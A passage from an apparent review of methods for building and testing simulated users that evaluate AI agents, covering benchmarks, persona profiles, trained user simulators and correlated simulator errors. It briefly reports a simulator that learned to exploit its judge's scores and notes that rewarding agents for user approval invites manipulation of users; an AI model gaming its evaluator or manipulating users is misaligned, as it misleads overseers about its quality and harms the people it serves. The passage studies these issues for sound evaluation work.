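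Individual replays show more clearly what goes wrong. In one pair, the simulated user wanted a name, description, logo and banner for a video channel. One agent delivered the logo and banner as image files. The other wrote only prompts that the user could paste into an image generator, and its workspace was empty. The simulated user told both agents that the result was perfect. If this happened often, an agent that didn't deliver what the user asked for would score about as well as one that did.

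In another replay, a real user had complained that a program's display wasn't updating. Terra, playing that user, told the agent which line of code to change. Overall, Terra's messages contained code about three and a half times as often as real users' did. An agent working with Terra gets help that most customers wouldn't give.

### From the next click to the whole shopping trip

Tests of simulated shoppers need a different kind of level, because a shopping session is a long series of small choices. UserArena, a benchmark that Zhao, Tang and colleagues published in October 2026, has five levels. According to Hengguang Zhou and colleagues, the levels first cover whether the simulator's output is valid, then behaviour sequences and personalisation, and finally outcomes.

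A simulator can predict the next action well and still get the length of a visit badly wrong. Suppose real shoppers have a 10% chance of leaving after each product page, and simulated shoppers have a 5% chance. A test of the next action would show a difference of only 5 percentage points. But real shoppers would view 10 pages on average and simulated ones 20, which gives a shopping agent twice as many opportunities to make a sale. A simulator that always predicted "view another page" would be right 90% of the time, but its simulated shoppers would never leave.

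Checking the outcome of a session doesn't replace checking the earlier levels either. A simulated shopper might buy as often as real ones but choose products that the person it represents would never want. With such a shopper, an agent that learned that person's taste wouldn't score any higher for it.

### Matching the test to the question

Counts of words and behaviours are a reasonable way to start testing whether a simulated user sounds right, provided that the developer reads each count separately and compares it with the differences between groups of people. These counts are most useful for finding specific faults, such as excessive politeness. Liu and colleagues criticise most existing tests of realism for judging only single conversations. Some faults show up only across many conversations, such as a population in which most users write code.

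Averages don't show whether a simulator preserves a particular user's goal. To check this, someone has to compare each conversation, and any files or database changes the agent produced, with that user's instruction or original session. A language model can do the first check, but people should review a sample of its judgments, especially where the user had to adapt to a new suggestion. In τ-bench, the written instruction is enough to decide most such cases, but in open-ended work the developer has to decide beforehand which choices belong to the goal.

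To check whether a simulator ranks agents correctly, a developer needs to compare its ranking with one based on real users, for several agents that differ in how they treat people. Nine agents are enough to expose a very poor simulator, but not to choose between two fairly good ones. A simulator can also rank agents correctly while overstating all their success rates by 20 points. To check those rates, the developer needs to compare simulated successes and failures with real ones, as Kantharuban and Mueller do.

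Developers can benefit from trying any test first on a few simulated users that are deliberately broken, with faults that would change the decision being made. For example, a company choosing between two sales agents could tell some simulated customers to favour one of them, and an airline could tell some to accept the wrong flight. The faults should affect only a quarter or a tenth of the conversations, because a test that detects them only when every user is broken would miss most of the faults a working simulator is likely to have.

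## Building simulated users from records of individual people

The easiest way to try to fix a simulated user that is too polite and too helpful is to rewrite its prompt. But in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, rewriting GPT-5-mini's prompt made the agent's success rate less accurate and lowered the User-Sim Index from 70.9 to 64.6.

Some habits did improve. The simulated user wrote 38% of its words in its first two messages, down from 43% and closer to the 32% for people. But it used dashes in 73% of its messages, up from 59%, whereas people used them in 1.7%. It also changed its approach in 6% of messages, down from 8% and further from the 12% for people. Of the 6.3 points lost on the index, about 4 came from the error-reaction part and nearly 2 from the larger calibration error. Rare emotional words weigh heavily in the error-reaction part, so the index may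 exaggerate the damage.

The researchers stress that the experiment is small and doesn't rule out better prompts. Their prompt described people in general, but in the tutoring and writing study by Dou and colleagues, simulated users did better with profiles of particular people. Several groups have since built on that idea by using recorded conversations to tell the language model that plays the user whom to imitate, without changing the model itself.

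### Commands with examples attached

Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *RealUserSim*, extracted 7,275 profiles from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They kept 21,637 of its 3.2 million conversations, all in English, with GPT-4o as the chatbot and at least three substantive turns. GPT-4o then read each person's conversations and wrote up to 15 commands, each with quotations from that person's messages. One command is to use "hmm" or "ahh" to show hesitation, and its quotations include "hmm i think the older people". Some profiles also include details such as age or education, which the person mentioned or a model guessed.

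In a τ-bench test, the simulated user's prompt contains the task, which determines what the user says, followed by the profile, which determines how they say it. The prompt gives the profile top priority because weaker models otherwise acknowledged the profile but kept writing polished prose.

The quotations are meant to prevent exaggeration. Some of τ-bench's original instructions describe a mood, such as being extremely distraught. Given that instruction, Llama 3 70B wrote stage directions about sobbing and choking back tears, while GPT-4o wrote only that it was really upset. With mood instructions, GPT-5-mini's messages averaged 1,218 characters and 16.7% contained words of frustration, compared with 514 characters and 2.1% without them. A word like "distraught" doesn't specify how much emotion to show or how often, so models interpret it differently. The same task can therefore be harder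 or easier depending on which model plays the user. With GPT-4o as the user, removing the mood instructions raised the agent's success rate in the shop from 60.5% to 77.2%.

An example can show the model how strong a trait should be, but Zhu and colleagues have only indirect evidence that examples help. In their main test, they removed any example taken from the conversation being simulated, so that the simulator couldn't copy it. This left 41% of travel profiles and 24% of business profiles with only commands. The simulator matched people's writing style less often in travel (17% of conversations) than in business (30%). But profiles improved the overall match least in technology, where only 12% of them had lost all their examples.

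That main test covered 600 conversations. GPT-4o played each user with and without the profile, then judged whether the result matched the original in five respects. The average match rate was 24.2% without the profile and 45.3% with it. Technical knowledge matched about 93% of the time in both conditions. For the other four respects (personality, writing style, sharing of information and pacing), the average rose from about 7% to 33% with the profile.

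A third is a large improvement on 7%, but it is hard to judge how good that is because the study doesn't report how often two conversations by the same person would match. The test is also weak evidence of how well the simulator predicts new behaviour, because only 70 of the 600 profiles came entirely from conversations other than the one being reproduced. For 150 people, the commands came from that same conversation.

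On τ-bench, the profiles lowered the success rate of a GPT-4.1 agent by an average of 3.2 points on airline tasks and 3.5 on retail tasks. Both drops are small compared with the variation from assigning different random profiles to the tasks, which moved a typical simulator's results over a range of 8 points on airline tasks and 6 on retail. The researchers describe the profiles as a realistic stress test, but their examples include failures by the simulated user as well as by the agent. In one, a curt simulated user asked the agent to cancel the reservations "as listed", and the agent cancelled four instead of two. A real customer might well cause that mistake. In another, the task told the user to insist on a refund and never agree to a cancellation, but the hesitant persona agreed at once. That failure isn't evidence about the agent, because the simulated user abandoned its task.

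### Revising a profile after trying it out

A profile can read well and still leave out what the simulator needs. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, therefore judge a profile by the conversation it produces:

1. A language model reads a recorded conversation and writes a profile with two parts, the task and the person's general behaviour.
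2. A simulated user with this profile talks to an assistant.
3. A judge model compares the simulated user with the real one and describes what the profile missed.
4. The first model rewrites the profile using this feedback.

The researchers then trained the profile writer, a model with 4 billion parameters, to produce the improved version directly, and left the simulator unchanged. In a test with a different simulator and judge from those used in training, resemblance to the original user rose from 3.41 to 4.95 on a scale from 1 to 10. Profiles written by the much larger GPT-5.5 scored 3.90. However, 200 of the 700 "original" conversations were themselves simulated.

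Training replaced vague descriptions in the profiles, such as "goal-oriented", with observable habits. The profiles also more often stated what a person does not do, for example that they don't give all their requirements at the start. These changes are consistent with exaggeration being the problem.

Mehri and colleagues also tested whether a profile carries over to a new task, using 147 people with at least two recorded conversations. They gave the simulator the task from one conversation and a description of how a user behaved in a different one. A description of a stranger made the simulated user much more like the real one than no description did, and a description from the same person's other conversation was modestly better. Most of the benefit on new tasks therefore comes from imitating any real person instead of relying on a language model's default user behaviour, and much less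 comes from matching the specific person.

This may be enough for a benchmark that needs a realistic population rather than faithful copies of individuals. In the same study, adding descriptions of behaviour also brought the spread of simulated behaviours closer to the spread among real people.

### A vector for each conversation

The profiles described so far can represent only people in the records. Kantharuban and Mueller built CUE (Calibrated User Embeddings) to generate new users as well. It turns each conversation into a vector of 1,024 numbers, so a person with two conversations has two vectors.

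Training starts with about 170,000 conversations, many of them between people acting out tasks such as booking a flight. At selected points in each conversation, four language models each write a reply in the user's place. Another model compares the real user with these replies and with five other people, then writes commands describing the user's style and how the user differs from language models and from other people. Filters reject commands that mention task details such as products or policies.

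An encoder learns to compress the conversation into a vector, and a decoder learns to turn the vector back into the commands. During training, the researchers change numbers, links and quotations in a conversation and train the encoder to produce nearly the same vector. This encourages it to ignore the subject and keep the user's manner. To create a new user, the researchers generate a new vector that resembles those from real conversations. They use a diffusion model, which works by gradually removing noise and is also used to generate images. The decoder turns the new vector into commands, which go into the simulator's prompt with eight messages from similar training conversations.

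CUE's training does not reward it for matching how often agents succeed with real users. The researchers tested this match afterwards, using the human τ-bench conversations described earlier. The table shows the results for newly sampled users. The RealUserSim rows come from the researchers' own adaptation of that method.

| Who plays the user | Instructions | Agent's success | Share of failures caused by the user |
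|---|---|---|---|
| People | Task | 61% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Standard prompt | 40% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RealUserSim | 26% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CUE | 29% | 34% |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | Standard prompt | 70% | 29% |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | RealUserSim | 56% | 59% |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | CUE | 71% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | Standard prompt | 40% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | RealUserSim | 30% | 84% |
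| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | CUE | 73% | 15% |

With Llama, the simulator without a persona came closest to the human success rate. CUE made Llama's conversations much harder for a judge to tell from human ones, but moved the success rate 11 points further from the human rate. Kantharuban and Mueller suggest that a persona can change how difficult the task is or how much the user cooperates, even as it makes the user more lifelike. With GPT 5.4 Mini, CUE made almost no difference to the success rate. RealUserSim came closest to the human rate with that model, but its simulated users caused nearly three times the share of failures that human users did.

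CUE's clearest success is with Gemini, where it cuts the error from 21 points to 12. Much of that reduction may have little to do with realism. When failures caused by the user or the test environment are excluded, the agent succeeded 84% of the time with both the standard prompt and CUE. Users caused few of the failures with the standard prompt, so most of the excluded ones apparently came from the environment.

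Simulated users could match the human success rate but fail in different conversations. To test for this, each human conversation was encoded and the resulting simulated user attempted the same task. Agreement was measured with an F1 score averaged over successes and failures. CUE scored 0.46 with Llama, 0.57 with GPT and 0.62 with Gemini. If human and simulated outcomes were unrelated but had the same overall rates, the scores would be about 0.44, 0.50 and 0.49. The standard prompt, which contains no information about the person, scored 0.50, 0.56 and 0.56, so a simulator can achieve most of this agreement just by failing on the same hard tasks as people.

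When two people attempted the same task and only one succeeded, the outcomes of their CUE counterparts differed 27 or 28% of the time, compared with 30 to 34% for two runs with the standard prompt. Encoding how each person wrote evidently didn't capture why one succeeded and the other failed.

For all three models with sampled users, CUE produced a mix of agent errors, such as choosing the wrong item or needlessly transferring the customer, that was slightly closer to the human mix than the standard prompt's. With GPT, the total variation distance from the human mix was 18 points for CUE and 24 for the standard prompt, but the confidence intervals overlap widely. Within individual pairs of failed conversations, agreement on the specific error was low for every method, with no F1 score above 0.24.

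An older method, *Know You First and Be You Better* (2025), extracts profiles from conversations and trains the simulator to follow them. In the same comparison, the agent succeeded with at most 14% of the simulated users from this method.

### Replaying a coding session with another agent

When someone works with an agent for an hour, what they want may matter more than how they communicate. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) turns a recorded session between a programmer and a coding agent into a test for other agents. Language models read the session and list the user's intents, or the outcomes and information the user wanted. Each intent has criteria for satisfying it and may have conditions for raising or dropping it.

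In one session, a programmer wanted a command-line tool to print its help text when a command was missing a required option. The recording yielded four intents:

- The tool prints the help text in that case and otherwise works as before. The user asks for this at the start.
- The changes are on a separate branch of the code. This has no condition.
- The agent reviews the changes. The user asks for this once the first intent is satisfied.
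- The tool also prints a short hint explaining why the help text appears. The user asks for this only if a review suggests it.

After each turn by the new agent, a language model checks which criteria and conditions the agent has met. Ordinary code then updates the status of each intent, and a language model writes the next message in the programmer's style. In one replay, the new agent's change also printed the help text when the option was present, so the simulated user asked it to correct that. The agent couldn't run the review command from the original session, so the user asked it to review the changes itself. The review didn't suggest a hint and the user never asked for one, but in another replay the review suggested one and the user requested it.

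A script of the recorded messages would have contained no reply to the failed review command. But one important decision, when to give up on a request, doesn't come from the recording. The simulated user gives up after four agent turns without progress, however patient the programmer was.

Kim and colleagues first had the simulator write the user's next message at each point in 89 recorded sessions. Its messages scored 53.2 out of 100 for similarity to the real ones. A simulator that was given the user's later messages and told when to send each one scored 51.3, and one given only the goals and criteria scored 26.3. This test measures how well the simulator reproduces the session its instructions were written from. It can't measure how closely the simulator's replies to a different agent would match the real user's, because the real user never replied to one.

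For that, the researchers used the complaints in the recordings. They replayed each session with two versions of the same agent, one told to repeat the actions the user had objected to and the other told to avoid them. A faithful simulator should usually give the second version a better score:

score = share of goals met × (real messages + 1) / (simulated messages + 1)

The message counts leave out the opening request. If an agent meets 80% of the goals and needs three messages where the original agent needed five, it scores 0.8 × (5 + 1)/(3 + 1) = 1.2.

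With SWE-WhatIf, the agent that avoided the objectionable actions won on 52 tasks, lost on 23 and tied on 14. Counting each tie as half a win, its win rate was 66.3%. With the three rival simulators, its win rate was between 50.6% and 55.6%, which chance could explain. The test makes clever use of limited evidence, but it covers only actions that the real user had already complained about. It also assumes that avoiding them makes the whole session better, which nobody observed.

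The simulator still made many mistakes. In 52% of a sample of replays, at least one simulated message requested work the real user had never wanted. When 16 people replayed part of their own sessions, they marked 49% of the simulated messages as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as unlike them. Three said the simulator kept insisting on something they would have dropped.

The replays also suggest that the best agent depends on how people work. GPT-6 Sol ranked first of five agents on the 35 tasks where every request was predictable from the start, but fourth on the 23 where some requests arose only in certain situations. Each agent attempted each task only once, so these ranks are uncertain.

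### What the records leave out

People adapt to the agent they use, and all RealUserSim profiles come from conversations with GPT-4o. Someone who learned to break requests into small steps for that model might not do so with a newer one. In the shopping study by Meshi and colleagues, simulators given conversations with a good assistant still misjudged how long people would talk to a bad one.

SWE-WhatIf has a stricter form of this problem. Its simulated user ignores anything for which the recording has no evidence. If a new agent fills the code with pointless comments and the agent in the recording didn't, the simulated user won't complain, so the new agent could go unpenalized for faults the old one didn't have.

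People who leave early are mostly missing from the records. RealUserSim requires at least three turns, and Mehri and colleagues require four messages from the user. Suppose 40 of 100 customers leave after one or two messages because the agent's first answer is useless. Such a filter leaves only profiles of the 60 who stayed. A new agent with an equally useless first answer would lose 40% of its real customers but perhaps none of its simulated ones. The records are unrepresentative in other ways too. WildChat's users are mostly young and well educated, and only 38 of the RealUserSim profiles describe people aged 55 or over. The coding sessions come from programmers who chose to publish their work.

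A bad experience can also end up in a profile as a personality trait. If someone writes in capitals after an agent has failed three times, a profile might describe them as aggressive, and the simulated user would then shout at an agent that had done nothing wrong. One RealUserSim profile includes a command to ask for more options when unsatisfied, which is safer because it depends on what the agent does. CUE's training also requires conditional commands for reactions such as pushing back. But a single conversation can't show whether someone is usually short-tempered or was having a bad day, and 66% of the people behind the RealUserSim profiles had only one conversation.

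SWE-WhatIf can make the opposite mistake, because it treats silence as acceptance. If a programmer noticed poor work but was too tired to object, the simulated user based on that programmer approves of it. Someone who stopped halfway through a project appears to have wanted only half of it.

These methods also use people's personal data in ways they may not expect. RealUserSim puts quotations from people's messages into prompts, along with guesses about them that are often wrong. In a check, 56% of the inferred ages and 58% of the inferred education levels were correct. Removing names may not make a profile anonymous. In a test by Mehri and colleagues, a language model was given a description of one person's behaviour and had to pick which of four others came from the same person. It was right 51% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. CUE samples new users, which avoids copying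 a whole person, but its prompts still contain messages from real conversations.

Kim and colleagues removed passwords and identifying details from the sessions on participants' own computers before uploading them. They deleted the sessions and simulated users after generating the replays. They warn that someone could otherwise use such a simulator to imitate a person without that person's knowledge.

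## Training a simulator on what users wrote

A profile describes the user a language model should imitate, but it doesn't remove the tendencies the model learned in training. Developers train chat models to give complete, well-organised and agreeable answers, whereas real users often type as little as possible, insist on a request or leave without a word.

*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) shows that these habits can persist when a model is told to play the user. In one test, the simulated user has asked a multiple-choice question, and the agent replies that it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o stayed in the user's role in only 39% of 2,000 conversations and offered an answer to its own question in the rest. In another test, the agent couldn't answer and suggested a different topic. GPT-4o stuck to its question 71% of the time. The smaller GPT-4o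 mini did better on both tests (80% and 89%), so a more capable assistant can be worse at playing a user. However, no people took these tests, and some people would also guess an answer or follow the agent to a new topic.

### Reversing the roles

The same researchers built UserLM, one of the specialised simulators that did badly on τ-bench, by training a model to write the human's side of recorded conversations:

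1. Take 478,498 English conversations between people and ChatGPT from WildChat, and remove near-duplicates. This leaves 384,336, of which about 344,000 serve for training.
2. Have GPT-4o read each conversation and describe the user's aim in general terms, such as getting recommendations for places to see in Algeria.
3. Train the model to predict each user message from the aim and the conversation so far.
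4. After the agent's last message, train it to produce a marker that ends the conversation.

In the notation used earlier, where Q(u | h) is the probability that the simulated user reacts with u after history h, training minimises:

loss = −Σ log Q(u | aim, h)

The sum runs over all the real user messages and endings. The loss is low when the model gives high probability to what people wrote.

The aim given to the simulator is deliberately vague. A developer needs an aim to steer the simulator towards a task, but if it included every detail, the simulator would just repeat them.

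Naous and Laban's team built UserLM from an 8-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3, which had learned to continue text but not to act as an assistant. They tested UserLM on PRISM, a separate collection of conversations between people and chatbots. Its perplexity there was 7.4, meaning it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely pieces of text at each step. The assistant version of the same Llama model had a perplexity of 36.3.

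The table compares how the simulators open, continue and end conversations. The last row comes from a program that detects machine-written text.

| Measure | People | UserLM | GPT-4o as the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words across opening messages | 94.0% | 94.6% | 74.4% |
| Overlap with the wording of the aim | 1.7% | 2.7% | 7.7% |
| Ending where the real user did (F1) | – | 0.64 | 0.01 |
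| Average probability of being human-written | 90% | 80% | 3% |

When the researchers started from the assistant version of Llama instead, the detector's average fell from 80% to 57%. Training on human messages apparently didn't fully remove the assistant's style.

### Why the agent's score fell

Naous and colleagues then had UserLM bring 65 maths and programming problems to a GPT-4o agent, ten times each. The agent solved 57.4% of them, compared with 74.6% when GPT-4o played the user. The researchers consider the lower figure more realistic, but no real users attempted the tasks, so there is no human success rate to compare it with.

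The separate results for the two kinds of problem suggest another explanation:

| | Maths, GPT-4o as the user | Maths, UserLM | Programming, GPT-4o as the user | Programming, UserLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts conveyed to the agent | 97% | 77% | 79% | 77% |
| Agent's success | 85% | 46% | 70% | 63% |

Every fact in the maths problems was needed to solve them, and UserLM left out nearly a quarter of the facts. In programming, where the two simulators conveyed about the same share of the facts, the drop was only 7 points. Judging from the overall averages, slightly under a third of the problems were maths, so maths accounts for about 12 of the 17 points lost.

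In 46% of the programming conversations, UserLM also added its own requirements, such as naming the function "rabbit" or avoiding Python's built-in minimum and maximum functions. Real users add requirements too, but an agent that follows an invented one may fail tests written for the original task.

The researchers' filters also made UserLM harder to help. The filters discarded its messages of more than 25 words, because these tended to reveal the whole problem at once, though some real users would paste it all in. They also prevented UserLM from ending the conversation, which some real users would do by giving up.

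On τ-bench, UserLM caused most of the agent's failures, which also suggests that it follows tasks badly. Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that simulators of this kind sometimes switched to the agent's role. UserLM kept to the user's role 94% of the time in the multiple-choice test, but τ-bench gives it a much longer instruction, with names, preferences and fallback plans. UserLM was trained on short aims that omit such details.

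Its messages are therefore realistic in many respects, but the success rates it produces can't be trusted when the user has to pass on exact facts. Developers of other simulators also present low agent scores as a strength. *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator trained on recorded financial sales calls and lists the lowest agent score on unusual requests among the simulator's advantages. A low score is an advantage only if agents would score similarly with real customers.

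### Writing messages that pass for human

Training a simulator to predict the recorded message treats that message as the only right answer, although the same person could have written many others. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Turing-RL, which instead rewards the simulator for writing messages that are hard to tell from real ones. The method is named after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person.

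They used two collections: PRISM, with 1,288 people who had at least six conversations each, and Reddit discussions, with 1,282 people. They set some of the people aside for testing. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model first learned to predict real messages, along with reasoning that might have led to them. Then it practised with GRPO, the form of reinforcement learning described earlier, writing four possible messages at each point. A much larger Qwen model acted as the judge. It read the person's earlier messages, compared the real next message with the generated one and gave a score s from 1 (the real one is clearly human) to 7 (the generated one seems clearly human). The reward was:

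reward = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

In one example, a person asked where rain comes from, and the agent explained and offered to say more about the water cycle. The person's real reply was "is it safe to drink the rain". The model's reply was "What is the water cycle?" The judge's explanation was that the question was logical, but that the person usually wrote in lower case and often skipped question marks. It gave a 3, for a reward of 0.33. A 4, meaning that the judge couldn't tell, would have earned 0.5.

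The formula caps the score at 5 because, in early experiments, the model learned to exploit the judge by writing messages that it rated much more human than the real ones. Scores of 6 and 7 therefore earn no more than a 5. The researchers also penalised messages much shorter or longer than the real one, and they instructed the judge to penalise copying the person's earlier messages, speaking as the wrong participant, rebutting claims that nobody made and using typical chatbot phrases. The researchers don't report that any of these other problems occurred.

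Next, 360 people read a person's earlier messages and judged which of two replies that person had written. The table shows how often participants chose the generated reply, with margins of error between 4.5 and 6 points.

| Training | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting messages only | 49% | 41% |
| Then rewarding similarity to the real reply | 50% | 52% |
| Then rewarding indistinguishability (Turing-RL) | 57% | 50% |

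A perfect imitation would be chosen half the time, although Wang, Zhang and colleagues treat a higher percentage as better. In chat, the model trained only to predict messages was already at about 50%, and Turing-RL exceeded that despite the cap. Its replies seemed more typical of the person than the person's own. On Reddit, further training clearly improved the results, but rewarding similarity worked as well as rewarding indistinguishability. An average near 50% is also weak evidence of realism, since participants who guessed would produce the same figure.

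Turing-RL's chat messages could pass for human, but they were poor predictions of what the person would say. When a different model scored how much of the real reply's content they captured, they got only about 5 points out of 100. Low scores may be unavoidable, because people can change topic unpredictably, such as from the water cycle to drinking rain. Each test covered a single message, so the results don't show whether the simulated user would pursue an aim through a whole conversation or leave at the right time.

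### Learning what the user thinks

People don't always say what they think of an answer. Someone who finds it useless may just rephrase the question. Two methods therefore train the simulator to write down the user's state of mind, which the agent doesn't see.

*HumanLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) divides a user's state of mind into six aspects: beliefs, goals, values, stance, emotion and manner of communicating. During training, the model describes one aspect at a time, and a judge checks the description against what the person wrote. The model also earns reward for complete replies. In a test, 111 people each answered a Reddit post and then compared three simulated answers with their own. Of these participants, 41% judged HumanLM's answer the most similar, against 31% and 28% for the two alternatives.

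On WildChat conversations, HumanLM scored 6.1 out of 100 for similarity to the real reply and UserLM scored 2.5. The same model trained with rewards for the reply alone scored 5.8, so learning the states added little there. This measure has the same weakness as the similarity measure in the Turing-RL study, because a plausible question that the person didn't ask scores almost nothing.

In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) train the simulator to judge the agent as well as reply to it. Before each reply, the simulator writes a private thought and a rating from 1 to 5. It also notes whether the agent followed the instruction and whether the user will criticise the agent, praise it or do neither, and adds a few words of any feedback. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro add these evaluations to WildChat conversations, then trained Gemma models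 of three sizes on about 130,000 of them. The satisfaction data are therefore Gemini's guesses about how users felt. Gemini found criticism in 14% of the users' reactions and praise in only 1%.

The researchers checked the simulators' ratings against real ones from the 909 tutoring and writing conversations that Dou and colleagues had collected. Each simulator rated the agent after every turn, and the researchers compared its average rating with the participant's. For the smallest model, training raised the rank correlation from 0.24 to 0.38. For the largest, the rise from 0.34 to 0.38 could be chance, and the prompted version did slightly better on tutoring alone. Training appears to help small models most, but even the best correlation, 0.40, leaves much of the variation in people's ratings unexplained.

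At all three model sizes, simulators trained only on the messages were slightly better at criticising the agent when real users would than simulators also trained on the hidden evaluations. Those trained with the evaluations were apparently too reluctant to criticise.

### Using the rating as a reward

The rating can replace the separate model that normally judges the agent during reinforcement learning. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues trained a small Qwen agent with different simulated users and rewards, then tested it on 1,024 WildBench tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked a list of requirements for each task.

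| Simulated user | Source of the reward | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained agent) | – | 28.8% |
| Prompted | Separate judge | 39.8% |
| Prompted | Simulated user's rating | 40.5% |
| Trained on messages only | Separate judge | 40.6% |
| Trained with hidden evaluations | Separate judge | 41.1% |
| Trained with hidden evaluations | Simulated user's rating | 41.4% |

Training with a simulated user, whichever one was used, produced nearly all the improvement. The five trained agents are less than 2 points apart, with standard deviations of up to 1 point. Those deviations cover repeated sampling from each finished agent but not repeated training, so the order of the five is uncertain. Gemini may also have favoured the agents trained with hidden evaluations, since it wrote the examples that taught their simulators to rate.

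The saving in computation is clearer. Using the simulator's rating instead of one from a 14-billion-parameter judge cut the computation for a training run by 55%. The prompted simulator's rating saved just as much, so a developer could get this benefit without training a simulator.

The private thoughts cover only what a user could notice, such as missing parts or the wrong format. This is realistic, but it means a fluent wrong answer could earn a high rating. Rewarding an agent for approval also gives it an incentive to manipulate users, as Williams, Carroll and colleagues demonstrated.

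### What each objective rewards

Suppose that at some point in a conversation, 70% of real users accept an offer and 30% object, and the simulator accepts with probability q. Training on recorded messages maximises:

0.7 × log q + 0.3 × log(1 − q)

This is highest at q = 0.7, the real rate. So with enough data and a flexible enough model, a simulator trained to predict messages learns how often people react in each way.

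A judge that scores one message at a time creates a different incentive. If acceptances earn 0.5 on average and objections 0.4, the average reward is:

0.5q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.1q

This is highest at q = 1, so the simulator does best by always accepting, even though every objection would also have been believable. The same holds for rewards based on similarity or states of mind if a fixed judge scores each message separately. Turing-RL includes a small penalty for moving away from the starting model, which limits this drift but doesn't remove the incentive. A simulator that always gives the most likely reaction can badly distort agents' scores, as in the earlier example of agents A and B.

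When a simulator is trained to predict users' messages, most of the loss concerns wording. It can lower its average loss by learning that people write "thx" while still predicting poorly when they will refuse. UserLM's missing facts show that good prediction on ordinary chats doesn't guarantee good behaviour on a new kind of task.

Experiments disagree about which objective produces the most human-like messages. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, the models that learned tricks to please a judge never won when two people compared their replies with real ones. A model trained to predict the real replies won 47% of comparisons, and one that also learned to reason before predicting won 50%. But in the Turing-RL study, a reward based on the probability of the real message did worse than the Turing reward.

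Several differences could explain this. The judge in the earlier study had only 3 billion parameters and checked for the same meaning and information as in the real reply. Turing-RL's judge had 397 billion parameters and checked for the person's own manner. Turing-RL also started from a model already trained on human messages. Its version of the rival method left out direct training on the real reply, and only a language model judged the result. A judge may therefore help refine a simulator that already writes like people, but the comparison doesn't show that a judge can replace training on their messages.

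Predicting messages is the only one of these methods that has produced an agent real people preferred, in an experiment by Suh and colleagues. The agent trained with hidden evaluations improved on a checklist graded by a model. Turing-RL and HumanLM were tested only on how closely their messages resemble human ones, since neither study used its simulator to train or score an agent.

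## What agreement among several simulated users can show

A simulated user may not react as people do, even if it has a detailed profile or was trained on real messages. Researchers therefore often advise running several simulators and reporting the spread of the scores. *Lost in Simulation* recommends this after finding that changing the user model moved an agent's score by nearly 9 points. A wide spread is a warning, because if an agent scores 70% with one simulator and 40% with another, at least one score is badly wrong. A narrow spread is harder to interpret, because scores of 68%, 70% and 72% may all be about right or all be 10 points too high.

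### What the spread measures

Each simulator's score can be split into three parts:

simulated score = real score + shared error + simulator's own deviation

The shared error is the error of the simulators' average score. Each simulator's deviation is measured from that average, so the deviations add up to zero. If the real score is 60%, the three scores above have a shared error of 10 points and deviations of −2, 0 and +2. Without the shared error, they would be 58%, 60% and 62%, with the same spread. Adding more simulators with the same shared error would make the team more confident in 70% without bringing the average closer to 60%.

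Language models have reasons to share errors, since they learn from similar text and most have had similar training as assistants. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. If K models have errors of the same typical size, with correlation ρ between each pair, the typical error of their average, relative to that of one model, is:

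√(ρ + (1 − ρ) / K)

For three models and a correlation of 0.77, this is 0.92, so averaging removes only 8% of the error. With a correlation of 0.2, it would remove 32%. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. But *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a similar problem when models estimated quantities that have a known answer. In three of its four tests, averaging 14 or 15 models hardly reduced the bias, whereas independent errors would have shrunk almost fourfold.

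Choosing more accurate models may not make their errors more independent. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), more accurate models agree more often when they are both wrong. Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee independent errors either. In one collection, two models with no publicly stated connection gave the same wrong answer to over 99% of the questions they both got wrong.

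On τ-bench, the agent looked better with most general-purpose simulators than with people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* concludes that agreement among simulators can show that a result doesn't depend on one model or prompt, but can't replace a check with people.

### Six models and twelve countries

*Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) tested how well disagreement reveals errors, using survey answers instead of conversations. Six language models from four families played randomly chosen people from 12 countries and answered 60 questions from two international opinion surveys. Zerhoudi averaged the models' results and compared the averages with the real answers. Some estimates were levels, such as the share of Kenyans who choose a given option, and others were differences between two countries.

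The test counted an estimate as invalid if it was more than 10 percentage points off, after allowing for sampling error, and left out estimates for which the data were inconclusive. The table shows how often the simulated users disagreed more for an invalid estimate than for a valid one, where 0.5 is chance.

| Estimates | Levels | Differences between countries |
|---|---|---|
| Shares choosing each option | 0.71 | 0.87 |
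| Shares choosing the models' favourite option only | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Average answer on an ordered scale | 0.51 | 0.72 |

In all three rows, disagreement among the models predicted errors in differences better than errors in levels. The 0.87 is probably partly due to easy cases, though. If hardly anyone in any country picks an option, the models can easily agree on a low share and be right. When only the models' top option for each question was included, the figure for differences fell to 0.61. The figure for levels fell below chance, so closer agreement tended to go with larger errors.

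Zerhoudi then split each model's error into three components:

error = part shared by all models and countries + part shared by all models but varying by country + the model's own part

The two shared parts make up 58% of the error variance. Of that shared variance, 65% is constant across countries and cancels when you subtract one country's estimate from another's. For example, if the models overstate trust in the courts by 12 points in both Poland and Mexico, the difference between the two countries is still correct.

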